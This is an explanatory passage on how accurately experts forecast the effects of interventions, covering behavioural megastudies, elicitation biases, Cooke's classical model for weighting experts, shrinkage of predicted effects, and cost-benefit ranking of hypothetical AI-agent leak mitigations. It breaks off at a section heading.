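In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academics to forecast the results of an experiment on motivation. They had paid 9,861 people online to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, and tried 18 ways of motivating them. Some earned a bonus for every 100 points, while others earned money for charity. The instructions differed in little more than one paragraph, and about 550 people tried each version, so the researchers could measure the differences precisely. They showed the academics the average scores for three versions and asked them to forecast the other 15.

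The average of the experts' forecasts put the versions in nearly the right order. Its rank correlation with the real scores was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation for a typical expert's forecasts was only about 0.4. Students ranked the versions as well as the experts did, and the average forecast of workers from the same online platform reached 0.95.

Forecasters did much worse in a study of gym visits. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katherine Milkman, Angela Duckworth and colleagues tested 53 programmes of messages and small rewards on about 61,000 gym members over four weeks. Twenty-four of the programmes (45%) significantly raised weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Behavioural practitioners, public health academics and lay people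 all failed to predict which programmes would work best.

In *Megastudy scepticism*, Collins (2022) considers it premature to conclude from this that such people can't rank interventions. Each forecaster saw only three of the 53 programmes, so each programme had five forecasts from practitioners, nine from academics and 17 from lay people. The programmes were also hard to tell apart, because the largest effect was an extra 0.4 visits a week and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 or more. Even someone who knew the true order would not have matched the measured order exactly.

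A later study of 22 text messages about flu vaccination avoided most of these problems. It covered nearly 700,000 pharmacy patients (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*), and the forecasters predicted the vaccination rate for every message. Collins reports that lay people's forecasts correlated at 0.6 with the measured rates, while those of the scientists who had designed the messages did not correlate with them. Neither group picked out the best message, which told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

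A group of experts can sometimes tell stronger interventions from weaker ones, especially when the gaps are large, but it may well miss the best one. If a panel rates approval far above training, the result is worth taking seriously, but the firm should treat two mitigations a few points apart near the top of the list as tied.

### Estimating how large the effect is

Someone can rank interventions well and still misjudge the size of their effects. The online workers who ranked the key-pressing versions well predicted the scores less accurately than the experts did, because many of them underestimated how hard everyone would work.

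The experts' average forecast was off by 94 points per version, only about 5% of the average score. But they had unusual help, because they knew three of the results and answered on a slider that ran from 1,000 to 2,500 points, a range the researchers had fitted to the actual scores. Even so, the experts underestimated the differences between versions. If one version scored 100 points more than another, their average forecast for it tended to be only 53 points higher.

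Forecasters in the gym study were much further off. *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into The Cynicism Trap* (Shaywitz, 2022) quotes the researchers' finding that the forecasts were 9.1 times too optimistic. The comparison group went to the gym 1.48 times a week. If a programme added 0.2 visits a week, a forecast 9.1 times too high would be about 1.8 extra visits, enough to more than double attendance.

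In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) compared forecasts with the results of 126 government trials involving 23 million people. The trials tested nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17%. The researchers asked 237 people to predict the average increase.

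| Forecasters | Number | Median forecast (points) | Forecast as a multiple of the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 237 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Researchers who had run no field experiments | 86 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 42 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Staff of government nudge units | 28 | 1.95 | 1.4 |

DellaVigna and Linos call the nudge-unit staff "almost perfectly calibrated", which is a little generous because the staff's median forecast was about 40% too high. The staff still forecast far more accurately than everyone else.

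A forecast of "no effect" is closer to the truth than any forecast that is more than twice the real effect. The overall median forecast of 4 points missed by 2.6, while a forecast of zero would have missed by only 1.4. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared behavioural scientists' forecasts, including those for the gym study, with rules such as "no effect", and this pattern helps explain the finding in its title. The comparison shows that a large predicted effect may be weak evidence on its own, although a firm can't choose among mitigations by assuming that none of them works.

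The scientists in the flu study underestimated the average increase in vaccinations by around 25%, but overestimates seem to be more common. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) collected all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website for predicting research results. The site had received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. On average, the forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger.

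The nudge study also found the opposite: experienced forecasters were clearly better than inexperienced ones at predicting the average effect, but no better at ranking the nudges. DellaVigna and Linos showed each forecaster three of 14 example nudges and asked for the effect of each. The median forecasts tended to be higher for the nudges that worked better, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant, and it was about as weak among experienced forecasters as among inexperienced ones. Fourteen nudges are too few to settle how well either group can rank them.

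### Why published successes mislead

The forecasters in the nudge study may have relied too heavily on what academic journals publish. In 26 published trials, the average nudge had an effect of 8.7 percentage points, six times the government trials' average. The published trials were smaller, with a median of 484 people per group compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. A small trial usually reaches statistical significance only if its measured effect is large, and researchers are less likely to write up results that aren't significant.

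The 2020 working paper concluded that selective publication could explain the whole gap between the two sets of trials. The published version, *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), lowered the share to about 70% and attributed most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

AI mitigations probably have a similar problem. A company has more reason to publish a case study if its approval step stopped a large leak than if its reviewers clicked "yes" to everything. A briefing that contains only published cases could therefore make a whole panel too optimistic, even if every case is accurate.

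### Judging one's own accuracy

Confidence is a poor guide to a forecast's accuracy. In DellaVigna and Vivalt's data, people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. In the key-pressing study, forecasters guessed how many of their 15 answers would fall within 100 points of the truth. These guesses predicted accuracy usefully among doctoral students, business students and online workers, but less well among the experts.

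The forecasters in DellaVigna and Vivalt's 100-project study therefore showed only one of the three skills. As a group, they had some ability to predict which effects would be larger, but they overestimated effects on average, and their confidence was a poor guide to which of their own forecasts were accurate. Giving more weight to confident experts might therefore make a panel's estimate worse.

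### Which experts predict better

In the key-pressing study, full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors, and if anything less. Citations made no difference either, though the experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better, and nor did having written a paper on the method. In the 100-project study, academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field didn't improve accuracy.

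The nudge-unit staff look like an exception, possibly because they worked in the setting they were forecasting and saw the results of trials there, including the disappointing ones. They had no such advantage on the published trials, for which their median forecast was 3.3 points and the measured effect was 8.7. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group extrapolated from the results it saw most often.

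This gives the firm a reason to look for people who regularly learn how their predictions turn out. A manager who audits a sample of approved bank transfers each month knows how many bad ones got through, but a consultant who designs approval systems and moves on to the next client may never find out.

Averaging the forecasts of even a few experts also improves accuracy. In the key-pressing study, the typical expert missed by 169 points per version. The average of five experts missed by 114 points, the average of 20 by 99, and the average of all 208 by about 93. The average of all 208 was more accurate overall than 96% of the individual experts, although about 37% of them beat it on any single version. Different experts did better on each version, so their errors largely cancelled out.

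The gym study shows the limit of averaging, since its forecasts came from three quite different groups and all three expected far too much.

### Language models as forecasters of effects

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the public plans of recent economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The models had no web access, and Vivalt used only papers whose results came out after each model's training data ended.

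GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, was tested on 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much the outcome usually varies between people. Most of the effects were also small. A forecaster who always answered "no effect" would have had a mean squared error of 0.040, compared with 0.021 for Astra. The square roots are about 0.20 and 0.15 standard deviations. Part of the remaining error is chance variation in the trials. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract that variation, the square roots are about 0.20 for "no effect" and 0.12 for Astra.

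The models' uncertainty estimates were also well calibrated. About 80% of the measured results fell inside their 80% intervals, and the intervals were wider for effects that were harder to predict. Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts were poorly calibrated, though they were tested on different kinds of question and mostly used older models.

Vivalt did not give the same questions to a human panel, so the study can't show whether models predict effects better than experts. The sample was also selective, since the main analysis included only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions that the models drew from the plans, largely because the rest had no clear match among the published results. Forecasts were more accurate for studies with longer plans, which suggests that panel organisers may help raters by describing each item in detail.

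The right way to test forecasts is to compare them with measured effects. A large language model can imitate how people answer a survey and still be wrong about what a treatment would change. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) rejects that resemblance as proof that a model can predict effects.

### Biases behind the errors

Some of these errors come from well-known biases in individual judgment. The best documented is overconfidence, which persisted even with careful questions in studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues that asked experts for intervals. An overconfident expert can give a reasonable best guess and still mislead the firm about how bad the outcome could be.

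Experts may be optimistic about interventions partly because people rarely spend a career on something they think is useless. Optimism also affects how people learn. In experiments by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, policymakers who saw a study's results changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. An expert who does the same might raise her estimate for approval from 30% to 40% after reading about a success, but lower it only to 37% after an equally informative failure. She would become more optimistic as she read more evidence, even if the evidence was balanced.

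Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, whereas the three known scores in the key-pressing study were evidence of how hard people work for money. Organisers should give panels relevant data, such as how many dangerous requests reviewers missed last month, and avoid numbers that only illustrate how to fill in the form.

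People also judge how common something is by how easily they can remember cases of it. In research by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many. An expert rating how well approval works may remember the reviewer who stopped a spectacular theft and overlook hundreds of bad requests that nobody noticed, which would make her too optimistic. A memorable disaster could just as easily make her too pessimistic.

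People's judgments can be insensitive to the size of a harm. In an American survey, separate groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. A panellist might similarly rate a mitigation 4 out of 5 whether it prevents leaks of a thousand customers' records or a million.

Forecasters in the gym study may have made a related mistake. They expected a programme that paid 725 shopping points (worth 52 cents) for a planned visit to work better than one that paid 300 points (worth $1.08). Collins suggests that people may have responded to the number of points instead of their value. But each programme had so few forecasts that the difference could be due to chance.

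### What forecasting tournaments show about AI

Forecasting tournaments provide the best record of how well people predict developments in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in 2022. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%, compared with about 0.4% for the superforecasters. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

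By 2025 the institute could score some of the tournament's nearer-term questions. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were significantly more accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. On three questions about AI benchmark scores and one about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave an average probability of 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters gave 10%. In this small set, knowledge of the field helped more than a good general forecasting record, though neither group did well.

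Language models have since caught up with people at this kind of forecasting. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the best models appeared to beat the crowd on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. A year later, Vivalt cited work by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI outperformed humans at forecasting geopolitical events.

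These results all concern forecasts of events, and none of them tests whether people can predict the effect of a mitigation. The near-term scores also don't show who is right about extinction, since someone can underestimate how fast AI will progress and still be right about how dangerous it is. Saeri and colleagues similarly say that their own panel's probabilities of catastrophe summarise what experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

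### How far the evidence applies to AI mitigations

The results of the behavioural trials were easier to predict than the effects of most AI mitigations in several ways. Gym attendance can be recorded every week, so researchers soon have thousands of outcomes that practitioners can learn from. The hypothetical firm, with a 20% chance of a leak each year, would see one about every five years. The firm's agent may also change with every update, whereas a text message stays the same for the whole trial. Finally, attackers will look for ways around the firm's approval step, a problem that the gym trials didn't have.

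Duckworth and Milkman note that the large trials have mainly tested messages, emails and small rewards over a month or two, and that laws and policies are much harder to assign at random. So these trials can't show how well experts would predict the effect of an audit law.

The direct effects of AI mitigations may be easier to predict than those of nudges, which are weak and work, if at all, through people's moods and habits. For example, if a firm removes an AI agent's access to records it doesn't need, an engineer can be nearly certain that the agent can't leak them through that route. It is still hard to predict how much the overall risk will fall once attackers look for another route.

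The closest test involving AI gives no reason to expect greater accuracy. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues asked about, the median forecast of how many novices would succeed with a language model was about five times too high. The forecast was about AI itself, not a mitigation, but the setting was controlled and the outcome was clear.

Experts are also not very good at judging how well results carry over from one setting to another. In *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) asked experts how well the key-pressing results would hold up under different conditions. The results were more stable across different groups of people than the experts expected, and the forecasts weren't very informative. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim about how findings from gyms and pharmacies apply to AI.

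Still, some of the findings seem likely to hold for AI risk mitigations. Averaging several people's forecasts should help wherever their errors differ, and there is no obvious reason why academic rank would matter more for predicting leaks than for predicting key-pressing. Large predicted effects also deserve suspicion, particularly when they rest on published successes. The size of the error is less likely to hold, since forecasts ranged from 25% too low to nine times too high. The gym study therefore doesn't justify a firm dividing every estimate by nine.

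The experts' estimates are probably most reliable for outcomes that people see often, such as how many bad requests a tired reviewer refuses. They are probably less reliable for the overall reduction in leaks, because that depends on rarer events and on what attackers do next, and few people have had the chance to learn from wrong predictions about those.

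## Testing, weighting and correcting expert estimates

An organiser can check a panel's accuracy with test questions whose answers she knows or will soon know. The scores may justify giving some experts more weight, or correcting an error the whole panel shares.

### Cooke's classical model

One well-studied weighting method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Each expert answers the test questions and the real questions in the same format. Asked what percentage of dangerous requests reviewers refused last month, for example, she gives three values:

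- a 5% value, with a 5% chance that the truth is lower
- a 50% value, with an equal chance that the truth is higher or lower
- a 95% value, with a 5% chance that the truth is higher

These values create four ranges. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026) explains how the model turns these answers into weights in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

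The organisers begin with the calibration score. They count how many truths fell in each range and calculate

T = 2N × Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where N is the number of test questions, sₖ is the share of truths that fell in range k, and pₖ is the expected share. An empty range adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. A standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts T into the calibration score C, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

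An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous intervals, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones:

I = average over the test questions of Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the fraction of the question's scale that the expert's range k takes up. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, extended to include the true value if it lies outside, plus 10% at each end.

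An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, but is zero if C is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the organisers try several, score each resulting combination on the test questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off whose combination scores highest. They then use the weights to average the experts' distributions on the real questions.

### Two experts and ten test questions

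Suppose experts X and Y answer ten test questions, and the truths fall as follows.

| | Lowest range | Second | Third | Highest range | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |
| Expert Y | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |

For X, the calculation is

T = 2 × [3 ln(0.30/0.05) + 3 ln(0.30/0.45) + 2 ln(0.20/0.45) + 2 ln(0.20/0.05)] = 10.6

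Half of the true values fell outside X's 90% intervals, so X is badly overconfident. Such overconfidence is common. When Calleo rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies, 75.1% had calibration scores below 0.05.

X's intervals are also narrower, which raises the information score. On a scale from 0 to 100, X might typically answer 25, 30 and 40 where Y answers 10, 30 and 60. If all their answers looked like this, X's information score would be 1.46 and Y's 0.41. Multiplying each expert's calibration and information scores gives 0.020 for X and 0.28 for Y, so X gets about 7% of the weight and Y gets 93%. With a cut-off of 0.05, X gets no weight. The calibration score usually decides the weights because it can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while the information score rarely differs by more than a few times.

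Ten questions are very few for a decision this lopsided. If one of the three true values in X's lowest range had been slightly higher and fallen in the next range, X's calibration score would have been 0.075. If one true value had fallen in Y's highest range instead of the third, Y's score would have been 0.24. With both changes, Y's score would have been about three times X's instead of 49 times.

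Luck can easily cause changes of that size. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more of ten true values with her 90% intervals. An expert whose "90%" intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of missing at most one and appearing excellent. Adding questions helps, but slowly. In Calleo's simulations, experts' intervals were only 65% as wide as they should have been, yet with 30 unrelated test questions their scores were still 0.05 or higher about a third of the time.

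Related questions provide even less information. If all ten concern the same team of reviewers in the same bad month, one surprise can make every expert wrong on all of them. Calleo proposes replacing N in the formula with an effective number of questions. He estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions in three published studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though this estimate depends a good deal on his assumptions. If X and Y's ten questions provided only as much information as 6.7 independent ones, X's score would rise from 0.014 to 0.07 and Y's from 0.68 to 0.80.

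### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally in 33 studies conducted between 2006 and early 2015. Performance weights gave the better combined estimates in 32 of them, measured by calibration multiplied by information.

That comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had asked how well the model performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue that Clemen raised.

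Clemen left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and used them to predict the answer to the missing one. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not in a second analysis of 40. Colson and Cooke question Lin and Cheng's results because some of the figures differ widely from published ones.

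They also argue that testing performance weights by leaving out one question is biased against them. Suppose two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts deserve equal weight, and together they predict 50%. If the organiser leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Leaving out a head likewise gives the missing head 32%. The example does show that the test is biased, but it also shows that performance weights are fragile with only ten questions, because a single toss can change them this much.

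Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the test questions and judged the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Their combined score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights.

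*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them. They did better because their intervals were more informative, although their calibration on the unseen questions was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A firm that mainly fears being surprised by an unlikely leak might reasonably prefer the wider intervals that equal weights produce.

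Both papers are by the model's inventor and his co-authors, and they judge the model largely by its own score. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this may automatically favour the model. There is some evidence from other measures. In an earlier analysis of 62 studies, which Colson and Cooke describe, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of predictions on unseen questions.

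Calleo also used a different measure, a standard error score for the three values, in simulations with eight experts and 20 test questions. On new questions, performance weights without a cut-off gave errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, they did little or no better than equal weights, because nearly all the weight went to one or two experts. The simulated experts' skill stayed the same, so real panels may gain less even without a cut-off.

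### Whether the differences between experts last

Weighting makes sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers in each study among the panel members a thousand times. If good scores were luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, when chance would produce two or three such studies. So differences between experts seem to persist across the questions within a study, though perhaps not in every panel.

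The same paper shows how unstable the weights can be. For an ice sheet study with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 questions, 560 sets in all. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had weights ranging from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

Performance weights helped most when the panel included a very good expert. If the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the performance-weighted combination scored 2.1 times as high as the equal-weighted one on unseen questions. Otherwise it scored only 1.2 times as high. A small panel on AI mitigations may not include such an expert, and its organiser probably won't have many good test questions. It is therefore safer to use the equal-weighted estimate as the main result and report a performance-weighted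 one beside it, preferably without a cut-off. If the two differ a lot, it is worth reading the written reasons of the experts who scored well.

Clemen also questioned whether the model encourages honest answers. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% intervals contain every true value scores 0.55, while an expert with one true value below its interval and one above scores 0.83. Someone who expected to get all ten right could therefore raise their score by deliberately getting two wrong. Colson and Cooke reply that the scores reward honesty in the long run, over large numbers of questions, but ten is too few to count as the long run. Few experts are likely to try this, and organisers can make it harder by not telling them which questions are tests.

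### Averaging distributions instead of answers

How organisers average experts' answers matters at least as much as whose answers they count. Suppose one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow interval that neither expert believes in. Averaging their distributions gives a range from 0 to 11, which covers both experts' intervals. In 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, averaging the ends produced results too badly calibrated to pass the usual 5% test.

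Combining experts' distributions also improves point estimates. In one food-safety study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200 with either kind of weighting.

Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error of the average of medians was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times that of the equal-weighted one. They call the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means a reduction of 39%. Equal weighting reduces error by 32%, so most of the benefit comes from asking experts for intervals and combining them properly, which a firm can do without test questions.

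To combine the experts' distributions with equal weights, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value from that expert's distribution, and repeats this thousands of times. The median of the draws is the panel's estimate, and the range that holds 90% of them is its 90% interval.

### Test questions for AI mitigations

Good test questions resemble the real ones but have answers that nobody on the panel has seen. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing an experiment that would answer the real question, even if nobody can run it, because this often brings to mind a similar experiment that somebody has run but not yet published. Several sources could supply test questions about AI mitigations.

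| Source | Example question | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard evaluation, before publication | What share of 500 disguised attacks will the filter stop? | The direct effect of a mitigation | Attackers who adapt later |
| Randomised trial | How many novices will finish a laboratory task with and without an AI model? | Judgments of cause and effect | Behaviour outside the trial |
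| Incident counts | How many of the agent's actions will trigger an alert next quarter? | Knowledge of how often things go wrong | What caused any change |
| Audit findings | How many of twelve access rules will the auditor find broken? | Judgment of how well firms carry out mitigations | Effects on harm |
| Implementation costs | How many staff hours will approval take in its first month? | Judgment of cost | Effectiveness |

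Forecasts already exist for at least one of these, the randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Parry and colleagues collected the forecasts, which were far too high. But one trial can't show who is reliably accurate, and this one measured the effect of AI, not of a mitigation.

It is less clear whether anyone has recorded expert forecasts of safeguard evaluations, audit findings or implementation costs. Evaluators could start with little effort by posting a test's design, collecting predictions for a week before running it, and then publishing the results beside the predictions, as researchers on the social science prediction site already do.

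AI benchmarks are another ready source of questions for testing experts. An organiser could give people the task that Lorenz and Fritz gave their simulated experts, which was to predict one AI system's score from the scores of the others. One of the benchmarks, CyberGym, has scores for 23 systems. But someone who can predict how well an AI system attacks software may be poor at predicting how well a mitigation would stop it. Questions about 23 systems on one benchmark are also closely related, so they count as far fewer than 23 independent questions.

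A firm's own records may be the best source of test questions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past price changes for its test questions because its real questions were about future ones. The hypothetical firm could use its approval queue in the same way, asking outside experts what percentage of fake dangerous requests its reviewers refused last month, how far that percentage fell on Friday afternoons, or how many requests went unanswered for an hour. Its own staff should skip any question whose answer they might have seen.

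Organisers should not choose only mitigations with impressive published results, because this makes optimistic experts look accurate. They should write the questions before they know the answers, or at least use every result from a given evaluation, including the disappointing ones.

Even a few test questions can catch misunderstandings. Murray and colleagues describe no test questions in the design of their cyberattack workshop. A practice question in the same format, with a short discussion of the answer, might have revealed the two experts' misreading in time to fix it.

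### How far the skill carries over to rare harms

Experts' performance on test questions best predicts their performance on real questions of the same kind. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored higher than their students on both calibration and information when the questions were technical. This suggests that test questions can detect expertise if they come from the relevant field.

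A high score on test questions about reviewers' refusal rates is therefore decent evidence that an expert can estimate next month's refusal rate. It is weaker evidence that they can estimate the chance of a leak, and very weak evidence that they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because someone who knows a great deal about tired reviewers may know nothing about organised crime. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts' scores differ for reasons peculiar to the test questions, their results on unseen test questions might not extend to the real ones. Organisers can almost never check this, because they don't expect to learn the answers to the real questions soon.

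Testing experts directly on rare events takes an impractical number of questions. Suppose an expert gives 100 separate events a 1% chance each, when the true chance is 3%. On average three will happen, but there is a 19% chance that at most one will. In that case the expert will look well calibrated despite understating the risk threefold. For events with a chance of one in a thousand, the expert would need to answer thousands of questions.

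A risk model lets the organiser use the scores only for the steps they are relevant to. She can weight experts by their performance on the refusal rate when combining their estimates of that step, and weight them equally for the number of attacks or the cost of a leak. That seems better than using one set of weights for the whole model, because the person who knows most about reviewers may know little about attackers.

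### Shrinking the predicted effect

Performance weights can't correct an error that every expert makes. If the whole panel predicts twice the real effect, the weights will only favour the least mistaken experts. Experts have been over-optimistic in this way in most of the large comparisons of forecasts with trial results, so the organiser may want to correct the panel's estimate as well as weight it.

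The simplest correction is shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards zero by an amount based on past errors:

corrected effect = predicted effect × (average measured effect / average predicted effect)

If measured effects on comparable questions have averaged half of the predicted ones, the organiser halves new predictions. A prediction that human approval will reduce leaks by 40% becomes a prediction of 20%. A firm with a starting risk of 20% a year should then expect a 16% risk with approval instead of 12%, which may change whether approval is worthwhile. The organiser should halve the predicted reduction, not the remaining risk, because halving the 12% would make approval look even better.

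The interval needs a separate correction. Suppose the panel's 90% interval for approval runs from 10% to 60%. Halving both ends gives 5% to 30%, which is narrower, even though the organiser has just learned that the panel makes large mistakes. She should instead base the interval on how much past results varied.

In an invented record, a panel predicted a 40% reduction for each of ten earlier mitigations, and the measured reductions were 0%, 4%, 8%, 12%, 16%, 20%, 24%, 32%, 36% and 48%. The average is 20%, so the multiplier is one half. But five of the ten results lie outside the halved interval of 5% to 30%. If approval is comparable to those ten mitigations, there is a 9 in 11 chance (82%) that its effect will fall between the smallest and largest of their measured reductions. A fair summary is therefore about 20%, with an 80% interval from 0% to 48%. A 90% interval would have to be wider,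 and should probably extend below 0%, because approval might make leaks more likely.

The multiplier is uncertain, and these ten results give it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.77. If the organiser has only two or three comparable results, she would do better to show the firm the estimate adjusted by several different multipliers than to give a single corrected figure.

### When shrinkage misleads

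Whether a correction improves an estimate depends on the comparison questions. The scientists' forecasts in the flu vaccination study were already too low, so shrinking them would have made them worse. For the hypothetical firm, the closest comparisons would be the predicted and measured effects of other checks that similar staff carried out on its own agent.

Some mitigations, such as removing an AI agent's access to old records, have nearly mechanical effects. If an engineer predicts that this will stop 98% of leaks of those records through the agent, halving that estimate to 49% would be unreasonable. A risk model is a better way to account for leaks through other routes.

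An average of one half could also arise if half of all mitigations work exactly as predicted and the rest do nothing because nobody maintains them. The multiplier would then be wrong for every individual mitigation, despite being right on average. A firm in that position should test whether approval works as predicted, for instance by running it for a month, instead of assuming it has half its predicted effect.

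Organisers who tell experts about past over-optimism and then reduce their estimates may correct for the same bias twice, because the experts may already have lowered their estimates. One way to avoid this is to collect estimates before giving the warning, correct those, and compare them with the estimates the experts give afterwards.

Measured effects can be wrong too. If the record consists mainly of published successes, the measured average will be too high and the multiplier won't shrink predictions enough. If the trials were short or the staff badly trained, the measured average may be too low for a firm that plans to implement the mitigation properly. Multiplying by one half also shrinks predictions that a mitigation will cause harm, but evidence that experts overestimate benefits doesn't show that they overestimate harms. It is safer to leave those predictions unadjusted and flag them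 for the firm to investigate.

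## Choosing mitigations from the ratings

Once the panel has estimated how much each mitigation would reduce leaks, the hypothetical firm can compare the savings with the costs. The firm's expected loss from leaks is $1 million a year. The effects and costs below are invented.

| Mitigation | Reduction in expected loss | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
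| A, human approval | 40% | $400,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | 1.6 |
| B, outside test | 25% | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | 2.5 |
| C, staff training | 10% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | 5 |

A and B tie on net benefit, and C comes last. C ranks first on benefit per dollar, and A ranks last. Net benefit is the better guide for a firm that can afford any of the three but will buy only one. Benefit per dollar helps a firm on a tight budget decide what to buy first, but it favours small, cheap mitigations. A firm that bought only C would keep 90% of its risk.

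Publishing both rankings is fairly easy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for investment in AI security, has one list of the areas that experts rated most important and another of the most cost-effective areas.

### How a correction reverses the order

Experts have often overestimated the effects of interventions, so the firm should check what happens if these effects are half as large and the costs stay the same. A then loses $50,000 a year, while B gains $25,000 and C gains $30,000, which moves C from last place to first.

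B is the best single purchase if the true effects are between 53% and 100% of the panel's estimates. C is the best between 20% and 53%, and A is the best only if the panel has underestimated the effects. A single ranking leaves this out, so it is more useful to report the smallest effect at which each mitigation pays for itself, which is 25% for A, 10% for B and 2% for C. Managers who can't tell whether approval prevents 20% of leaks or 40% may still be fairly sure that training prevents more than 2%.

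The choice of measure also changed the ranking in a real exercise. In *Threat management priorities for conserving Antarctic biodiversity*, Lee, Terauds and colleagues (2022) worked with 29 experts to estimate the benefit, feasibility and cost of strategies for protecting Antarctic wildlife until 2100. Under severe warming, managing non-native species and disease had the largest benefit of any single regional strategy but ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness. Reducing the impact of human activity ranked first because it had about 40% as much benefit but cost $11 million instead of $763 million.

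When Lee and colleagues replaced the experts' best estimates with their most pessimistic or most optimistic ones, the same three strategies remained the most cost-effective, but their order varied. It is therefore safer to identify a group of top strategies than a single best one.

### Buying more than one mitigation

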